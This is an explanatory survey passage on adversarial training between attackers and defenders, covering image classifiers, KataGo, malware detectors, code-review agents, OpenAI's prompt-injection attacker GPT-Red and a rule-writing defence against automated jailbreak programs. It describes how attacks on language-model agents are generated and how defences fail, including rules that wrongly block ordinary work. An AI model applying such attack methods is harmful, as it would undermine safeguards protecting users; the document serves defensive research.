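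Eighty rounds cut the worst error in the tests sharply, to 13.1 per cent. But the classifier could still lose its resistance to earlier attacks. At a budget of 0.4, the classifier from round 80 had an error of 3.1 per cent when the attacker reran the method on it, but 68.8 per cent against the attack from the first round.

### Anticipating the attacker's reply

In an alternating update, the defender treats the current attack as fixed and changes $u$ in the direction that lowers $f(u, v)$. But the attack will change in response. If $v^*(u)$ is the attacker's reply to $u$, the slope that matters to the defender is

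$$\frac{df}{du} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial v^*}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}.$$

An alternating update uses only the first term. The second is the part of the change in loss that comes from the attacker's reply.

Hamm and Mehra approximated the reply by a single gradient step, $v + \gamma\,\partial f/\partial v$. The full slope is then the ordinary gradient of a different loss,

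$$f(u, v) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial f(u, v)}{\partial v}\right\|^2.$$

The added term is a sensitivity penalty, which is large when a small change in the attack would raise the loss sharply. It pushes the defender towards settings where the attacker has little to gain by adjusting. For the loss $uv$ the penalty is $\gamma u^2/2$, which pulls $u$ towards zero. With $\gamma = 1$, 100 steps bring the two sides to within about 0.01 of the solution, whereas without the penalty the same number of steps moved them away from it.

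For the gradient attack on MNIST, the altered images take the place of $v$. At a budget of 0.2, the classifier trained with the penalty had a worst error of 8.5 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent after 80 rounds of taking turns and 15.7 per cent when updating both sides together without the penalty.

The penalty's benefit is less clear than these figures suggest. When the attacker reran the method on the finished classifier, the error was 2.7 per cent with the penalty and 2.6 per cent without it. The penalty's whole advantage here came from lower error on stored attacks made for other classifiers. At a budget of 0.3, the worst error was lower without the penalty, at 13.0 per cent compared with 14.4 per cent with it. On CIFAR-10 at the largest budget tested, 40 rounds of taking turns gave a worst error of 42.2 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for anticipation.

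### An attack from outside the trained class

All these attacks take a single gradient step. Hamm and Mehra then trained a small neural network to alter the images, with the same budget of 0.2. This raised the error of the classifier trained with the penalty from 8.5 to 95.6 per cent, and the round-80 classifier's error to 100 per cent. Since the threat model had not changed, both classifiers had been this weak all along, but the gradient attack had not revealed it.

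The defender can train against the attack network instead. On MNIST, the resulting classifier had an error of 1.0 per cent against a newly trained attack network and 10.9 per cent against the gradient attack, which it had not been trained against. On CIFAR-10, the same approach gave little protection against the gradient attack. With a budget of 0.06, the error was 24.8 per cent against the attack network and 73.3 per cent against the gradient attack, compared with 79.0 per cent for an undefended classifier.

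Let $\mathcal{V}$ be all the attacks the threat model permits and $\mathcal{V}_1$ the smaller class used in training. For any defence $u$,

$$\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}_1} f(u, v) \;\le\; \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} f(u, v).$$

Training both sides together can therefore support a claim about $\mathcal{V}_1$, if the attacker searched that class well. It gives no upper bound on the loss from the rest of $\mathcal{V}$. It also gives no lower bound on the minimax value unless the defender can show that no other defence does better against $\mathcal{V}_1$.

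Hamm and Mehra suggest training against whichever of several attack types is currently the most damaging. This makes $\mathcal{V}_1$ larger, but it is still a list the defender wrote in advance.

### Exploitability

Game theorists measure how far a strategy is from optimal by its exploitability. For a defence $u$, this is the extra loss that the best attacker can cause compared with the minimax value:

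$$E(u) = \max_v f(u, v) - \min_{u'} \max_v f(u', v).$$

For the firm with all three spam filters, the minimax value is 15 per cent. Filter A has an exploitability of 45 points, B of 30 and C of zero.

In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) computed exploitability for defenders of small computer networks. The defender puts a honeypot, a monitored decoy, on one connection, and the attacker chooses a route from an entry point to a valuable machine. Linear programming finds the best random placement, but it has to be rerun whenever a machine leaves the network. Sayed and colleagues trained six language models on examples solved by linear programming to predict the new placement, and tested them on 1,524 such changes.

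| Method | Average exploitability |
|---|---|
| Solver | 9 |
| Best trained language model | 217 |
| Equal probability for every placement | 480 |
| Most central connections first | 636 |

A defender who favours central connections does worse than one who chooses blindly, because an attacker who knows the rule can avoid those connections. Without the special training, none of the ten language models tested did better than choosing with equal probabilities.

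Validation loss, the usual measure of a model's error on examples held back from training, was a poor guide to exploitability. The trained model with the lowest final validation loss had an exploitability of 452, while the one with the highest loss had an exploitability of 217, the lowest of the six. The two rankings were nearly reversed across the six models, though the correlation is not statistically significant with so few models. Sayed and colleagues saw the same problem within single models, where the versions with the lowest validation loss were more exploitable than later ones.

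Validation loss measures how closely the model reproduces the solver's written answer, but an attacker cares only about the least protected route. Suppose the best defence watches each of ten equally valuable routes with probability 10 per cent, so an attacker gets through 90 per cent of the time. One model predicts 12 per cent for five routes and 8 per cent for the other five. Another predicts zero for one route and divides the probability equally among the other nine. Both predictions are at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the best defence, but the attacker can get through 92 per cent of the time against the first and every time against the second. Their exploitabilities are therefore 2 and 10 percentage points.

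Some of the measured exploitability comes from badly formed answers. Even the best model gave a valid set of probabilities only 72 per cent of the time, and Sayed and colleagues scored the invalid answers without correcting them.

Exploitability could be computed because the networks had at most 25 machines, few enough to list every route. For a large neural network, neither the best attack nor the minimax value is known. A tester can still train a fresh attacker against the finished defence, which gives a lower limit on the defence's worst-case loss.

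### Remembering every earlier attack

The digit classifier lost its resistance to old attacks because each round of retraining used only the latest one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a defender that retained what it had learned in earlier rounds. The defender was KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. It was known to have a weakness that let an opponent get it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group, which a human player could easily have prevented.

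Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The training data included games from all earlier rounds, and the final KataGo beat all earlier attackers. But the last attacker, trained against the final KataGo, won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. The attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defence and won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search depth. It still relied on a ring-shaped group, but with the stones arranged differently. A person would see these variations as much the same trick, but KataGo had learned to handle only particular versions of it.

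Two years later, a malware detector trained in a similar way appeared to do much better. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used MAB-malware, an attack tool that learns by trial and error which harmless-looking changes get a malicious program past a detector. In each round, they added the modified programs that evaded detection to the training data and kept all those from earlier rounds. The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection when the tool attacked the finished detector.

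| Malware family | No retraining (%) | One round (%) | Repeated rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.4 | 45.3 | 1.9 |
| DCRat | 96.0 | 90.0 | 0 |

One round of retraining barely helped against DCRat. The tool found 155 new disguises in each of three rounds and none after that. For Strab, the average number of queries per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall for any family.

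Jurečková and colleagues describe the results for Mokes and DCRat as zero exploitability. But they measured it with the same tool that had produced the training data, so the result covers only the changes that this tool makes and finds. The test was also small, as the percentages correspond to about 50 malicious files per family. Even with no evasions among 50 files, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent. Testing the detector against a new attacker built differently, as was done with KataGo, would reveal more about its worst case.

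### Learning during a sequence of queries

The two sides can also adapt while an attack is in progress. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues modelled this as an "Adversarial Markov Game". The attacker submits images to a classifier and sees only the label it returns. The attacker starts with an image that already gets the desired wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original picture. The attack succeeds if the image ends up within a set distance of the original after at most 5,000 queries.

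The defender compares each query with the last one it judged hostile. If the two are similar enough, it returns the second most likely label instead of the true answer, which misleads the attacker about where the boundary is. Half of the queries come from ordinary users, so the defender can't mislead everyone.

Both sides use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The defender learns how similar two queries must be to count as part of an attack. The attacker learns how large to make its steps and, in later stages, how to transform images so that its queries look unrelated. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for two attacks, BAGS (a guided random search) and HopSkipJump (which estimates the direction of the boundary).

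| Stage | BAGS (%) | HopSkipJump (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no defence | 5 | 100 |
| Trained attack, no defence | 100 | 100 |
| Standard attack, fixed defence | 0 | 7 |
| Attack trained against the fixed defence | 93 | 85 |
| Defence trained against the standard attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack trained against that defence | 30 | 2 |
| Defence retrained against that attack | 0 | 0 |
| Both learn at once | 0–5 | 1–23 |

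Whenever the defence trained last, the attack success rate was zero. An evaluation that stopped there would make the system look unbreakable, because the attacker had not yet responded. The stages where the attack trained last are a better guide to the worst case. By that measure, learning still helped the defender a great deal, cutting the success rate of BAGS from 93 to 30 per cent and that of HopSkipJump from 85 to 2 per cent. Accuracy for ordinary users stayed above 91 per cent.

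When both sides learned at once, the outcome depended on the training settings and the rewards. HopSkipJump succeeded 23 per cent of the time in the best case for the attacker and 1 per cent in the best case for the defender. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous learning is not guaranteed to converge. Success rates levelled off over successive rounds, which they take as a sign of an equilibrium for each combination of attack and dataset.

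Such an equilibrium does not extend to other attacks. HopSkipJump adapted by a different method, OARS, succeeded 50 per cent of the time against the trained defence. After the defence retrained against OARS, the rate fell to 5 per cent. The defence also works only by misleading people who query the model, so it does nothing against an adversarial example prepared on another model.

### Populations of attackers and defenders

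A single attacker that trains against a single defender may settle on one trick, and the defender then learns to stop only that trick. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained pairs of language models this way and found that the attacks tended to become less varied, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones.

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained four attackers and four defenders together. The attackers edit a real program so that it does a new task but contains a hidden security flaw. The defenders review the edit. An attacker earns a reward only if the program builds, passes its tests and does the task, and a working exploit confirms the flaw. The attackers also write harmless edits, so that a defender can't succeed by flagging everything. Every 50 rounds, the system removes the weakest member of a group and replaces it with a variation on stronger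 ones.

The table shows how well the defenders told flawed edits from harmless ones in four programs they had not trained on. The score is the average of accuracy on flawed edits and accuracy on harmless edits, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Training | Score on unseen programs (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed examples only | 59.3 |
| Attacker that does not learn | 60.8 |
| One attacker and one defender | 61.4 |
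| Four attackers and four defenders | 64.8 |

The full system scored 87.0 per cent on the program used in training. Most of what the defenders learned therefore did not carry over to other programs, though an opponent that kept learning and a larger population both helped. False alarms would be a serious problem in actual use, where few edits contain flaws. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that if 5 per cent of edits were flawed, only about 31 per cent of the defender's warnings would be correct, even on the program it had trained on.

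They also warn against judging progress by the reward during training. A defender's reward keeps rising if the attacker has stopped improving, and a steady score can mean either that both sides are improving or that neither is. So they compared each side with frozen early opponents. The attackers' evasion rate rose from 19 to 37 per cent against early defenders but stayed around 14 per cent against current ones, which showed that both sides were improving. But the attackers only learned new ways to hide the kinds of flaw on a list fixed before training, so the results don't cover other kinds.

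OpenAI also used a population of defenders to train GPT-Red, its prompt injection attacker. The attacker may change one tool result or a small number of non-crucial files that the defending agent reads, and can try several versions before submitting one. It earns a reward if the submitted attack works and a real attacker could carry it out. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing to do anything. Training against many defenders keeps the attacker from specialising in the quirks of one.

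GPT-Red found successful attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6, which OpenAI's researchers hardened with it. They report that GPT-5.6 is highly robust on a wide range of tests, but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Defences that learn from successful attacks

Retraining a large model takes time, and attackers can exploit the old version in the meantime. *Self-Evolving Defense* (September 2026) instead gives an AI agent a growing set of written rules and leaves the model unchanged. After each task, a judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes a rule that describes when the danger arises, what to check and how to respond. Before each new task, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

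The researchers tested the defence against two programs that rewrite jailbreaks in response to the agent's answers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98 to 17.8 per cent and X-Teaming's from 50 to 7.8 per cent. In one sequence of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10, including the earliest ones, when the agent had no rules yet. Those successes took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with 3 against the undefended agent.

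Another test, with GLM-5.2 as the agent, measured how much continuing to learn added to a fixed set of rules. X-Teaming succeeded 23.4 per cent of the time without a defence, 13.4 per cent when the system stopped writing rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4 per cent when it kept writing them. The rules from the first 100 requests therefore provided 10 of the 14 points of improvement.

Continued learning can also make the agent worse at harmless tasks. On one set of these tasks, its score fell from 66.9 to 63.1 per cent, partly because the judge mistook legitimate steps for harmful ones and the new rules then blocked similar tasks. With a fixed set of rules, the score was 64.7 per cent.

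The system stores only attacks that succeed, so it cannot learn from a new kind of attack until one has succeeded. The researchers also expect it to protect less well against attacks that differ greatly from earlier ones. An attacker who knows how the system learns could save a new method for the most valuable target, or deliberately trigger failures that lead to overly strict rules, so that the agent refuses ordinary work. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming do neither, so their success rates do not measure the best response to a defence that learns.
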